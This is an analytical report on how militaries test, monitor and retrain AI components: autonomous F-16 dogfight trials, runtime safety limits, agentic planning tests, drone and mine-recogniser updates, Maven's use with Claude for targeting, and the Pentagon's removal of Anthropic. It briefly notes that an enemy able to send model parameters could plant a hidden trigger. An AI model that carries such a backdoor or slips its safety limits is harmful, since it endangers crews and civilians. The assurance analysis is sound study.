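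*Autonomy for the World*, the contractor Shield AI's own account, describes the training and tests an agent had to complete before it flew. The agent trained in millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents. Engineers then tested it in a more detailed simulation and on real aircraft hardware. They expected it to shoot down its opponent in more than 90 per cent of the matches in which it attacked, and to be shot down in fewer than 10 per cent of those in which it defended. They also scored the smoothness of its control and the accuracy of its gun attacks.

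The first flights took place from 1 to 16 December 2022. ACE and an Air Force programme on longer-range combat shared the 12 flights, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. A real aircraft flew against simulated opponents. Engineers could swap one programme's agent for the other's in minutes, and could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours.

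DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems in the live flights but some differences from the simulated results, which it does not describe. The programme had planned an earlier phase with smaller aircraft, and DARPA said skipping it saved a year or more.

By September 2023 the X-62A had made 21 flights for ACE, and the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024). Shield AI told The Aviationist, in *AI Agents in Action* (2024), that in one four-week period engineers changed more than 30,000 lines and adjusted up to 8 million parameters in each agent. Aerospace America reports that engineers often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or in the air.

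They could work this fast because the aircraft's safety did not depend on the agent. A separate system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft safe. The Air Current reports that this system was proven in the late 1990s and did not change in the X-62A's 2022 upgrade. Safety pilots on board could also disconnect the agent.

Other precautions are part of the test plan. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a safety analysis for a proof-of-concept flight with a neural-network controller, requires the team to plan every scenario in advance and simulate it before take-off. The aircraft must also keep enough distance for a safety pilot to recover if the test goes outside its limits. The analysis covers only part of what an operational system would need.

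In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team progressed from defensive manoeuvres to attacks and then to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. According to Shield AI, a fight had to stop if the aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other, and the minimum altitude was 10,000 feet. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, aircraft flying straight at each other would have gone from 2,000 to 1,000 feet apart in less than 0.6 seconds. Hardly any pilot could notice and correct an error in that time, so the gradual build-up and the automatic limits probably mattered more than the switch in the cockpit.

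### What the dogfights measured

Safety pilots never had to disconnect the agent during the dogfights, according to Kohler. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes a team member as saying the agents did not violate the training rules that human pilots follow. Neither account gives how many times the automatic trips intervened, which would show how close the agents came to the limits.

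Aerospace America reports that the Air Force and DARPA have not disclosed how often the agents won. Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng told TWZ that the company's fighter agent wins 99.9 per cent of its engagements. He did not say how many engagements that covers or describe the opponents, so for now the figure is a sales claim.

The most informative result came from early flights, when pilots found that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively for a gun attack. They suggested a rule that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers built the rule into the training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately, though it publishes no measurements. Such a fault may not show up in a simulated kill rate, because an agent can win simulated fights while flying in a way that would make people unwilling to fly near it.

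An update that lowered an agent's success in attack from 98 to 91 per cent would still meet the thresholds for flight, so engineers couldn't rely on them to catch regressions. Neither Kohler nor Shield AI reports how successive versions performed in the same fights. The trials are strong evidence that engineers can change a learned agent quickly without losing the aircraft, but they don't show how often a change made the agent worse at fighting.

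DARPA also wanted to know whether pilots would trust an agent to fight while they managed the wider battle. Test pilots flew small L-29 jets with cockpit sensors that recorded their physical reactions, which gave researchers clues about how much the pilots trusted the agent. In May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, flew in the X-62A's front seat, a flight Hatch and Kozaitis describe in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*. He publicly showed trust in the agent, but a single flight is almost no evidence that the agent is trustworthy.

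### Live sensors and ordinary F-16s

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A's dogfight tests did not yet include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. Flights in 2026 addressed the lack of real-world sensors.

According to Army Recognition, Lockheed Martin announced in February that an agent trained in simulation had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A. In an April test called HAVE HEAT, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. It does not state the number of attempts or whether the T-38 tried to escape.

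A parallel test, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another company's agent on the aircraft and tried stronger rules to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The blended team finished all ground testing for both programmes within three months.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested a gentler kind of safety limit on the same aircraft. Many runtime assurance systems switch abruptly to a fallback, but this one blends the pilot's command with a recovery manoeuvre. The manoeuvre's weight ranges from 0, where the pilot's command passes unchanged, to 1, where the manoeuvre replaces it. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a human pilot flew the aircraft and in some cases deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, area or g-force. The software kept the aircraft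 within all of them. The result is encouraging for learned agents, but none flew in these tests, and an agent may give commands that no test pilot would think of.

The Air Force has also begun to move these trials to ordinary fighters. Under the VENOM programme, contractors fitted standard F-16s with a kit that lets the pilot hand control to an AI agent, and take it back, with one switch. DARPA (2026) announced in July that such an aircraft was flying under AI control with its core software unchanged. The announcement contains no performance figures or reports of failures. It quotes James Valpiani, DARPA's programme manager, as saying that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in war. Tests with several aircraft are to follow.

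DARPA expects this work to help the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Aerospace America reported in 2024 that the Air Force had selected Anduril and General Atomics to design and build test versions. The evidence from VENOM and the X-62A will only partly apply to these jets, because both have a pilot on board as part of the protection. An uncrewed jet has to rely on its automatic limits and on an operator whose radio link an enemy may jam. In 2024, according to TWZ, Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, said that neither civil nor military aviation had a way to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems.

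### The National Academies' verdict of 2023

The pace of the X-62A trials was unusual for the Air Force. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of an expert committee's study, described a test system that had served aircraft well for some 70 years. Developmental testers first checked that an aircraft was safe and met its specification. Operational testers then checked whether typical crews could carry out missions with it. An aircraft that failed the second stage went back to the first. The committee found that this arrangement does not work for AI because models need continuous testing and retraining as conditions change.

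The Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for integrating, testing and maintaining AI. In the few examples the committee knew of, such as Project Maven, the service had added AI to a major system after fielding it. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this". The committee thought that aircraft would need equipment to record usable training data and send it back, and that new versions of the AI would need tests under old and new conditions.

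It found no commercial product that would do all this for a military user. Commercial systems usually rely on a fast, constant data link to a large computing centre, which a unit near the front may not have. Some units would therefore need computers and trained people on site to retrain and retest models.

The finding that the Air Force lacked a process should no longer be taken as current. The 2025 guidebooks replace the strict sequence of phases with testing throughout a system's life, and VENOM gives engineers a small fleet of ordinary fighters on which to repeat the X-62A's methods. But the guidebooks aren't binding, and Lugo and Davis found in late 2025 that the purchasing rules still set no common threshold for retraining. The X-62A's engineers also worked at a large test base, with the aircraft, computers and test pilots in one place, so their speed is weak evidence of how fast a unit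 with a poor radio link could do the same work.

### Testing agents that search, plan and delegate

Flight agents at least have a narrow job and a fixed set of controls. A newer kind of agent is a language model with memory, software tools and a loop that lets it take many steps without a new request. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use such agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing, but the two guidebooks give little specific guidance for it, because one excludes decision aids that don't physically act and the other leaves generative AI for later.

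Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. Testers assume, for example, that they can bound a system's behaviour and inputs, that the system behaves repeatably, that its objectives stay stable and that old results remain valid. They think AI agents weaken all eight assumptions. A programme may therefore run every required test and still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

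Some argue that testers should judge the whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of searches, tool calls and decisions that leads to an answer. Suppose an agent plans a river crossing and relies on an old report that a bridge is intact. If the bridge happens to be standing, an evaluator who sees only the plan will pass it. A record of the agent's steps would show that it relied on an outdated report, a mistake that might ruin the next plan.

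Reliability also falls as trajectories get longer. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98 per cent of the time and errors are independent, it completes all of them without an error only 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰). In practice the errors won't be independent, because each step's output becomes the next step's input. Tests of single steps therefore can't replace repeated runs of the whole task.

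An agent's memory can also change its behaviour after testing, even if nobody updates the software. Over a month of use, for example, the agent might store the fact that a certain colonel rejects every southern route, and stop suggesting them. Testers could save the agent's memory at the time of the test, later rerun the same tasks with the saved and current memories, and compare the results. Richard and colleagues want approvals to have expiry conditions and a named owner, so that permission to use the agent lapses unless someone renews the evidence.

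They doubt that anyone can yet justify a broad claim such as "the agent plans reliably". Narrower claims may be possible: that the agent works within a defined set of missions, that software blocks certain actions, or that results vary between runs by no more than a measured amount. For instance, an army could give the planning agent no way to send orders to an artillery battery, then test that restriction directly. If several agents work together, testers also have to run them as a group, because two plans that are valid separately may conflict when staff combine them.

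The paper reports no new trials, and even its narrow claims depend on methods that are not yet mature. It also does not fully assess whether people can supervise such agents, because that requires experiments with human subjects. This is a large omission, since an officer's approval will often be the last check on a bad plan. Still, the paper's proposals are more useful than a single accuracy score because each one specifies a test to run and when to repeat it.

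### How much a few dozen flights can show

Even a perfect series of flights would demonstrate only moderate reliability. The table uses the trial formula from the theory section and assumes that every trial succeeded, the trials were independent and the software did not change.

| Test on the X-62A | Number of trials | Reliability shown at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, by flight | 21 | 87% |
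| HAVE HEAT, by intercept | 27 | 89% |
| HAVE HEAT, by flight | 8 | 69% |
| Blended safety limits, by scenario | 14 | 81% |

These figures are too favourable because engineers changed the ACE software almost daily, so no single version flew 21 times, and because several intercepts on one flight share the same weather and target. At this rate, flying the 299 trials needed to show 99 per cent would probably take years, and engineers would replace the agent long before the trials ended.

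Test flights are much better for disproving an assumption than for estimating a failure rate. One sortie was enough to reveal a difference between simulated and real flight, or a manoeuvre that made pilots uncomfortable, because the sensor, agent, airframe and crew were all working together. The blended limits are supported mainly by a mathematical proof, and the 14 scenarios likewise tested an assumption, that the real aircraft behaved enough like the model in the proof.

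The crews in these trials were test pilots, who know more about the software and its likely faults than ordinary squadron crews would. Operational testing is needed to find out whether typical crews would notice the same problems.

The opponents were also easier than an enemy would be. The F-16 pilots of 2023 made their own decisions, but they followed training rules and faced software that changed almost every day, so they had little chance to find one agent's weaknesses. An enemy who had recovered a wreck, or watched the same version for a month, would have a better chance. Testers could imitate this by freezing one version, letting a squadron fight it repeatedly for several weeks, and recording whether the agent starts to lose.

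## How fielded systems are retrained and updated

An army can freeze one version of a learned component for a test, but in a war it has to update the component regularly because the enemy changes its camouflage, winter comes, and companies replace the models they supply. A mistake or delay at any step of an update leaves units with a component that is out of date or has new errors.

### One update from start to finish

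In January, the reconnaissance drone is flying over snow and white netting with a recogniser that engineers trained in summer. The table gives invented times for one update in a well-organised army.

| Step | Who does it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the drop in performance | An analyst in the unit | 3 days |
| Collect footage | Drone crews and signals staff | 2 days |
| Label it | Imagery analysts | 8 days |
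| Retrain | The supplier's or the army's engineers | 2 days |
| Test for regressions | Testers who did not train the model | 3 days |
| Approve | The programme office, with safety staff and lawyers | 5 days |
| Distribute | Signals staff and drone crews | 1 day |
| Monitor | The analyst in the unit | Continuous |
| Roll back if necessary | Drone crews, on the commander's order | Minutes |

Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, distinguish two kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answers don't, as when it snows. Software can often detect this from the images alone. In concept drift, the correct answers change, and repairing the model usually takes newly labelled data. For example, if the enemy captures 50 of the army's own trucks and drives them into battle,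 the images look the same as before, but "friendly truck" is now sometimes the wrong label.

The analyst can check the labels directly, by reviewing 50 of the day's labels at random each evening and raising the alarm if 6 or more are wrong. If the recogniser is still 95 per cent accurate, this happens on about 4 per cent of days. If accuracy has fallen to 80 per cent, it happens on 95 per cent of days. But a fall to 90 per cent, which doubles the number of errors, sets off the alarm on only 38 per cent of days and could go unnoticed for most of a week. The check works less well if all 50 labels come from one or two flights, and it stops when the analyst has more urgent work.

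Collecting footage is slow because video files are large. An hour of video compressed to 5 megabits a second takes 50 hours to send over a radio link that carries 100 kilobits a second. Crews therefore have to choose short clips or carry disks to the rear. Ships have a similar problem. According to *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026), a trade blog post from Nexithon Technologies, five American destroyers are to get a system that detects and classifies nearby vessels and sends selected clips ashore for retraining.

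If the software that selects clips sends only those on which the recogniser had low confidence, engineers will never see the fuel trucks that it labelled as tanks with high confidence. Adding some randomly chosen clips takes more transmission time but lets engineers see some of those errors.

An hour of clips sampled at one frame per second gives 3,600 frames to label. If drawing and naming the boxes takes two and a half minutes a frame, the work takes 150 hours, or about four days for five analysts. Having a second analyst label every frame independently doubles the time to eight days. Two analysts may agree and still be wrong about what is under a net, and the best label then comes from troops who later reach the vehicle. Secrecy adds to the delay because only people with the right clearance can view the footage. Operators supply some labels without extra work when they correct the recogniser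 during a flight, but these cover only the mistakes they notice, and a vehicle that the recogniser failed to box may get no correction at all.

Retraining is often the quickest part of an update. Engineers mix the winter images with the old summer ones, and testers then check the new version for regressions. The drone's small computer may not have room for the full model, so engineers store each parameter less precisely. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Latent AI*, a catalogue entry from the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, describes software that shrinks models to a fraction of their original size with "minimal accuracy loss". Even when the average loss is small, accuracy can drop sharply on a single type of truck, so testers have to test the exact file that will fly.

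Approval of an update depends on whether the change stays within what officials originally allowed, which the American rules leave partly open. Medical regulators have tried to speed up approval. Afdideh and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers specify certain model changes in advance, so that a later update can follow an agreed plan. They also cite audits that found manufacturers' submissions persistently lacked the technical details needed to judge a model's reliability. An army that approved updates this way would need to be stricter about those details, because the plan replaces some later reviews.

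Sending out the finished model is much easier than getting footage back. A recogniser with 10 million parameters at four bytes each takes 40 megabytes, which the same radio link can carry in 53 minutes. At one byte per parameter, it takes 13 minutes. Each drone must verify that the file is complete and comes from the army, because an enemy who could send parameters could plant a hidden trigger. Drones that are away or out of contact will keep the old version for a while, so crews' screens need to show which version they are flying.

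The analyst then repeats the daily check on the new version. If that version does badly, crews can reload the old file, provided it is still on board. But the old file gets only 40 per cent of snow images right. Rolling back would replace an unknown fault with a known one, so the commander may prefer to ground the drones.

The update takes 24 days. If the enemy changes something important every 60 days, the recogniser is out of date 40 per cent of the time. A 6-day update would reduce this to 10 per cent, and a six-month update would never catch up. Dropping the second analyst's labels would save four days and reduce the figure to about 33 per cent, but the army might then train the recogniser on more wrong labels.

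### Project AMMO and the search for sea mines

The US Navy used to need about six months to put a new model on its underwater drones. The drones scan the seabed with sonar, which forms an image from the echoes of sound pulses, and the model picks out shapes that could be mines. Before the drones had such models, sailors had to go through the recordings themselves and tell explosives from fish traps. Officials told Bloomberg in 2024 that a model needs retraining for new terrain, since objects look different on sand than on rock or among debris.

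The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit started Project AMMO in 2022 to shorten the update cycle. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai*, an entry on one of the suppliers, the software has to monitor models after deployment, get data off the drones, retrain the models quickly and prepare each one for its hardware, so that the Navy can validate and redeploy it. One tool groups similar images so that developers can find new types of target faster.

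Five companies supplied these tools, and separate teams at Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the models that recognise mines. According to ExecutiveBiz's report on the unit's June 2024 announcement, the Navy tried the whole arrangement in an exercise in autumn 2023. It collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider set of threats and returned them to operators. Updates took 97 per cent less time, according to the announcement.

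Domino Data Lab, whose software connects the other tools, has published its own figures, and it gave shorter times in a later account.

| Who gave the figure | What became faster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project leader, 2024 | Putting a model on the drones | 6 months | Less than a week |
| Supplier, earlier account | Putting a model on the drones | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| Supplier, earlier account | Retraining | 12 months | 2 weeks |
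| Supplier, later account | Putting a model on the drones | 6 months | 6 days |
| Supplier, later account | Retraining | 12 months | 6 days |

A 97 per cent cut from six months leaves five or six days, so the announcement is consistent with what the project leader and, later, the supplier said. The accounts may match only because all three are based on the same exercise. The length of the whole cycle is less certain. It fell from 18 months to 12 days if deployment starts only after retraining ends, but both totals are shorter if the two overlap.

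Part of the gain comes from sending updates by radio. Crews used to take a drone out of the sea to change its model, but the Navy can now send the file when the drone surfaces. That part of the claim is easy to believe, and anyone with access to the drones' logs could confirm it from the dates.

Neither Bloomberg nor the innovation unit's announcement names anyone who tests an updated model before it goes back to sea. Sailors still review the images that the drones send them, but this only checks individual detections. The innovation unit gave the five companies "success memos" for their work, but it had sponsored the project and was not an outside judge.

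The officials in Bloomberg's report also credited the technology with halving the time it takes to search the seabed. Missions needed 10 fewer sailors and ended two days sooner. These changes benefit the crews, but they don't show whether the drones miss fewer mines, which matters more for the safety of ships that pass through later. If a model has a 95 per cent chance of finding each mine and its errors are independent, it will find every mine in a field of 20 only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰).

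The Navy clearly wants more of Domino's AI software. The first contracts had a ceiling of $7.5 million. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that the project was expanding beyond mines, and in April 2026 Domino won a contract worth up to $99.7 million while the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. In Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026), a Domino executive says drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in a week rather than a year. He was describing what the software could do, and the Navy had no immediate comment. A week would be enough only if the Navy already had sonar images of Iranian mines.

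Fast updating is now a general aim of the Navy. Two Navy Department leaders write in Breaking Defense's *Updating Navy warships at the speed of software* that ships can receive combat system updates at sea. According to GovCIO's *Navy CTO*, the main measure in the Navy's data and AI strategy is "mean time to effect", the time it takes to turn operational data into a result in battle. On its own, this measure would reward a team for skipping a regression test. The Navy could avoid this by also reporting how many cases each update broke.

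### Project Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform from the American company Palantir that combines data from many sources and flags possible targets. CSIS calls it real software that people use, but points out that Palantir built it for intelligence and targeting, so it can't plan missions or keep thousands of drones out of one another's way.

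On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, which has a lasting place in the budget and the normal purchasing system. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of the fiscal year (30 September). In the memorandum, which DefenseScoop (2026) obtained, Feinberg argued that the new status would provide stable funding for sustained development.

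Making Maven a program of record also changes who is responsible for it. Particle.news' *Pentagon Makes Palantir’s Maven an Official Program of Record*, which relays a Reuters report, says oversight was to move within 30 days from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, to the Pentagon's AI office. The Army was to handle future contracts. According to Bloomberg (2026), the memorandum also promised that formal status would enable rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for performance. The promise is welcome, but it suggests that at least some of these standards were still missing nine years after the project began, when American forces were already using the system widely in the middle of a war.

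Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Maven with Claude, Anthropic's language model, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. They also report that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

These numbers measure output. The first day's total would have been 1,000 targets whether 20 or 200 of them were wrong. To calculate an error rate, the Pentagon would need to record what the system proposed, what reviewers changed and what investigators later found at each site. Engineers need the same record to retrain the system, because without the investigators' findings they can only teach it to agree with its reviewers.

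Updating a platform like Maven is also harder than updating a single recogniser, because its parts depend on one another. Afdideh and colleagues list changes earlier in a data pipeline among the usual reasons to retrain a model. For example, engineers might improve an image model by splitting the label "tank" into "tank" and "self-propelled gun". A separate program that ranks targets by label might then leave out the guns because nobody had added the new category to it, even though each component would pass its own test. According to CSIS, the armed services are building their own systems on top of Maven or beside it, so an update can affect systems that its engineers don't know about.

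### Front-line data in Ukraine

CSIS traces Ukraine's counterpart, the battlefield management software Delta, to a digital map that volunteers drew in 2016 so that soldiers in Donbas could see what was in front of them. Developers then added applications as units asked for them, including live drone video with AI analysis and a way to tell friendly drones from hostile ones.

Delta now takes in data from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, electronic warfare equipment, allied intelligence and civilians who report what they see through a chatbot. This gives Ukraine an advantage in collecting training data because much of the material already flows into one place, though someone still has to select and label it. CSIS describes these feeds as inputs to a shared picture of the battle, but doesn't explain how footage becomes training data or how often engineers update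 the models on the drones.

The variety of equipment makes testing harder. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, and a front-line workshop with a new model has to guess which test results from one type apply to another.

CSIS reports that target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine, and that a strike by a single small drone still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. It is less consistent about full autonomy. It first says that nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out an entire mission by itself, with Russia's V2U the closest, but later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both could be true under different definitions of "fully autonomous", but both claims warrant caution.

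Drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. That figure measures how often armies use drones, not how often the drones hit their targets. For example, a unit might launch 100 drones and have 40 stopped by jamming and bad weather. If the recogniser locks onto a target on 50 of the remaining 60, and 40 drones hit, the hit rate is 40 per cent of launches, 67 per cent of the drones that arrived, or 80 per cent of lock-ons. A manufacturer could honestly advertise the last figure, but a commander planning how many drones to bring would need the first.

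To check any such figure, an outsider would need to know what the manufacturer counted, which software version the drones were running and who confirmed the hits. Video from a second drone can confirm a hit, but an army at war has good reasons not to publish it, and units may keep footage of their successes more carefully than other footage.

### Who holds the data and the right to retrain

An army that wants to update a component without its supplier needs the labelled images used for the original training, the parameters (weights), the training software and the legal right to use them for a new version. Without the original images, engineers can still retrain the model on, for example, winter footage, but they can't mix in the summer images that keep it from forgetting. If they lack the parameters, they can use the images to train a new recogniser, but they lose most of the evidence about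 the old one. If only the legal right is missing, the army has the technical means to retrain the component but can't lawfully do so.

Customers have even less control over commercial language models. The supplier normally keeps the training data and the weights, so the customer can change only its instructions to the model and the software around it. The supplier also decides what the model refuses to do. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, complained in The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* that Anthropic's policy preferences were "baked into the model". He was right that a customer can't train such preferences out without the weights, but this applies to every company that keeps its weights, although other companies' preferences may suit the Pentagon better.

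CSIS wants the government to own the software that coordinates its drones, so that a chief executive can't disable it, while private firms develop it. Government ownership would help protect the coordinating software, but it wouldn't give the Pentagon the weights of the commercial models that connect to it.

### The removal of Claude

Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". When talks broke down, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk on 5 March 2026, a label it had previously used only for foreign firms. KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the Pentagon as refusing to let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command".

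The next day the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed an order to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the order also applied to contractors' work for the Pentagon. Davies alone could exempt critical activities that had no alternative, and applicants had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. At the time, Claude was the only model from an AI company on the Pentagon's classified systems, and American forces were using it in the war with Iran.

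The 180 days ended on 2 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the work in Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had therefore either granted exemptions or missed its own deadline by at least a week. In October, about seven months after the order, it told MeriTalk that it had stopped using the company's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

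The courts did not stop the removal. A federal judge in California sided with Anthropic on 27 August against broader government restrictions. On 25 September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld the company's designation as a supply-chain risk by two votes to one (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

Seven months is much longer than AMMO's six days, but the tasks were very different. AMMO uses purpose-built software to replace one version of a mine recogniser with the next. Claude was part of other companies' products, each with instructions written to suit how Claude behaved. A new model may respond a little differently to "list the most urgent targets", or leave out the doubtful cases that the old one put at the end. Engineers also can't make the change gradual by blending old and new parameters, as they can with two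 versions of one network, because the models have different structures and the Pentagon doesn't hold Claude's weights.

Every task therefore needs a fresh comparison. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, depending on the model. Newer models may do better, but the range shows how much the error rate can change when one model replaces another. Michael's evidence for the Maven switch was that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. He may well be right about what users think, but users who would notice a slow answer at once might never notice a wrong coordinate that looked plausible.

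Michael believes the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model, whatever one thinks of the dispute. The aerospace company Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it didn't depend on a single supplier for any part of its work. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply models for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

This protects against losing a supplier, but it multiplies the testing. If each of the eight companies released a new model every three months, the Pentagon would have to evaluate 32 models a year, or one every 11 days, for every important task. Its January strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation facilities, workforce or legal staff to match, and that deploying a model before anyone has mapped its failures will teach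 operators not to trust it. They support removing older bureaucratic barriers, so they don't object to speed itself.

A supplier can also change a model without withdrawing it, such as by retiring an old version that a unit has spent months testing. The approval clause in NSPM-11 addresses this, but it would not have prevented the Claude case, in which the government ordered the removal. A programme office can prepare for both by keeping a second model connected and running the same test tasks on it every month. It would then at least know which tasks would get worse if it had to switch.

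### Failures that field records miss

Field records have a great advantage over laboratory results because they come from the conditions the system actually meets, including those no tester thought of. They are also good evidence of how quickly an update is put to use, since the file and the first mission that used it are both dated.

These results are poor evidence that an update improved anything. AMMO's search times may have halved because of the new models, or because crews gained experience or searched an easier seabed. The Navy could separate these causes by running the old and new models on the same sonar recordings after each mission, which would need no extra drone. Nobody can rerun the Iran campaign without Maven, but the Pentagon could give a sample of the same intelligence to analysts working without it and compare the two lists of targets. Few commanders would spare the analysts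 during a war, though.

Missed targets are harder still to count. If sailors look only at the shapes a model has flagged, they learn how many alarms were false but not how many mines the model missed. They could also check a random sample of the unflagged shapes. Suppose a mission leaves 10,000 unflagged shapes, and sailors look at 300 of them and find no mine. At 95 per cent confidence, there could still be almost 100 mines among the 10,000. To bring that below 10, they would have to look at about 2,600 shapes, which would use up much of the time the model had saved.

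Other failures go unrecorded because nobody attributes them to the model. If a munition dives on an empty barn, a crew watching from a distance may blame jamming. The people who choose the images for the next update then don't learn of the recogniser's error.

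## Operators' reliance on automation in accidents and experiments

Armies investigate when a weapon kills their own side's aircrew, whereas a munition that hits an empty barn may leave no useful record. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, batteries of Patriot, an American system that tracks and destroys missiles and aircraft, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. These accidents are direct evidence of how crews rely on automation, but only indirect evidence about learned components, because Patriot's software classified targets by rules that programmers had written.

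### How a Tornado came to look like a missile

Late on 22 March 2003, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, the pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 17,900 feet when a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles picked up the aircraft on its radar.

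The Tornado's flight profile matched the software's stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars and so threaten the battery itself. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them. The battery also sent a coded query to the aircraft's IFF ("identification friend or foe") transponder, which should have replied automatically but did not. The track now met every criterion, and the crew fired in self-defence.

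The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The board of inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

The board found eight groups of contributory factors. Most of them concern a safeguard that might have prevented the launch.

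| Possible safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Narrow criteria for anti-radiation missiles | The criteria covered many types available worldwide, not just the known Iraqi threat |
| Encrypted IFF reply (Mode 4) | The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the crew did not know about |
| Unencrypted IFF reply (Mode 1) | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
| A wider view of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery |
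| Training | The crew had practised recognising generic threats, but not the specific Iraqi ones or false alarms |
| A safer route home | The published procedures took no account of where the Patriot batteries were |

The missing Mode 1 codes may have mattered less than the others. The board concluded that their absence made the accident more likely, but a power failure in the transponder could have disabled both modes.

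US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the command's investigators attributed the misidentification to the transponder's failure and found that the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement. They found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined. The British list is more useful for preventing another accident, because some transponders will fail in any large air campaign, and an air defence system has to be safe when they do.

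Neither inquiry could measure how much each factor contributed. Such an investigation can establish the sequence of events in detail, but it examines only the occasion when the crew fired. To find out how often crews distrusted a false symbol and held fire, investigators would also need records of near misses.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights

The Navy jet was shot down in April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook it for an incoming Iraqi missile. Their agreement would be little better evidence than one group's opinion if all three were looking at tracks classified by the same kind of software, rather than different information.

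The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or loss of life. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same airspace, more than 4,000 for every hostile missile.

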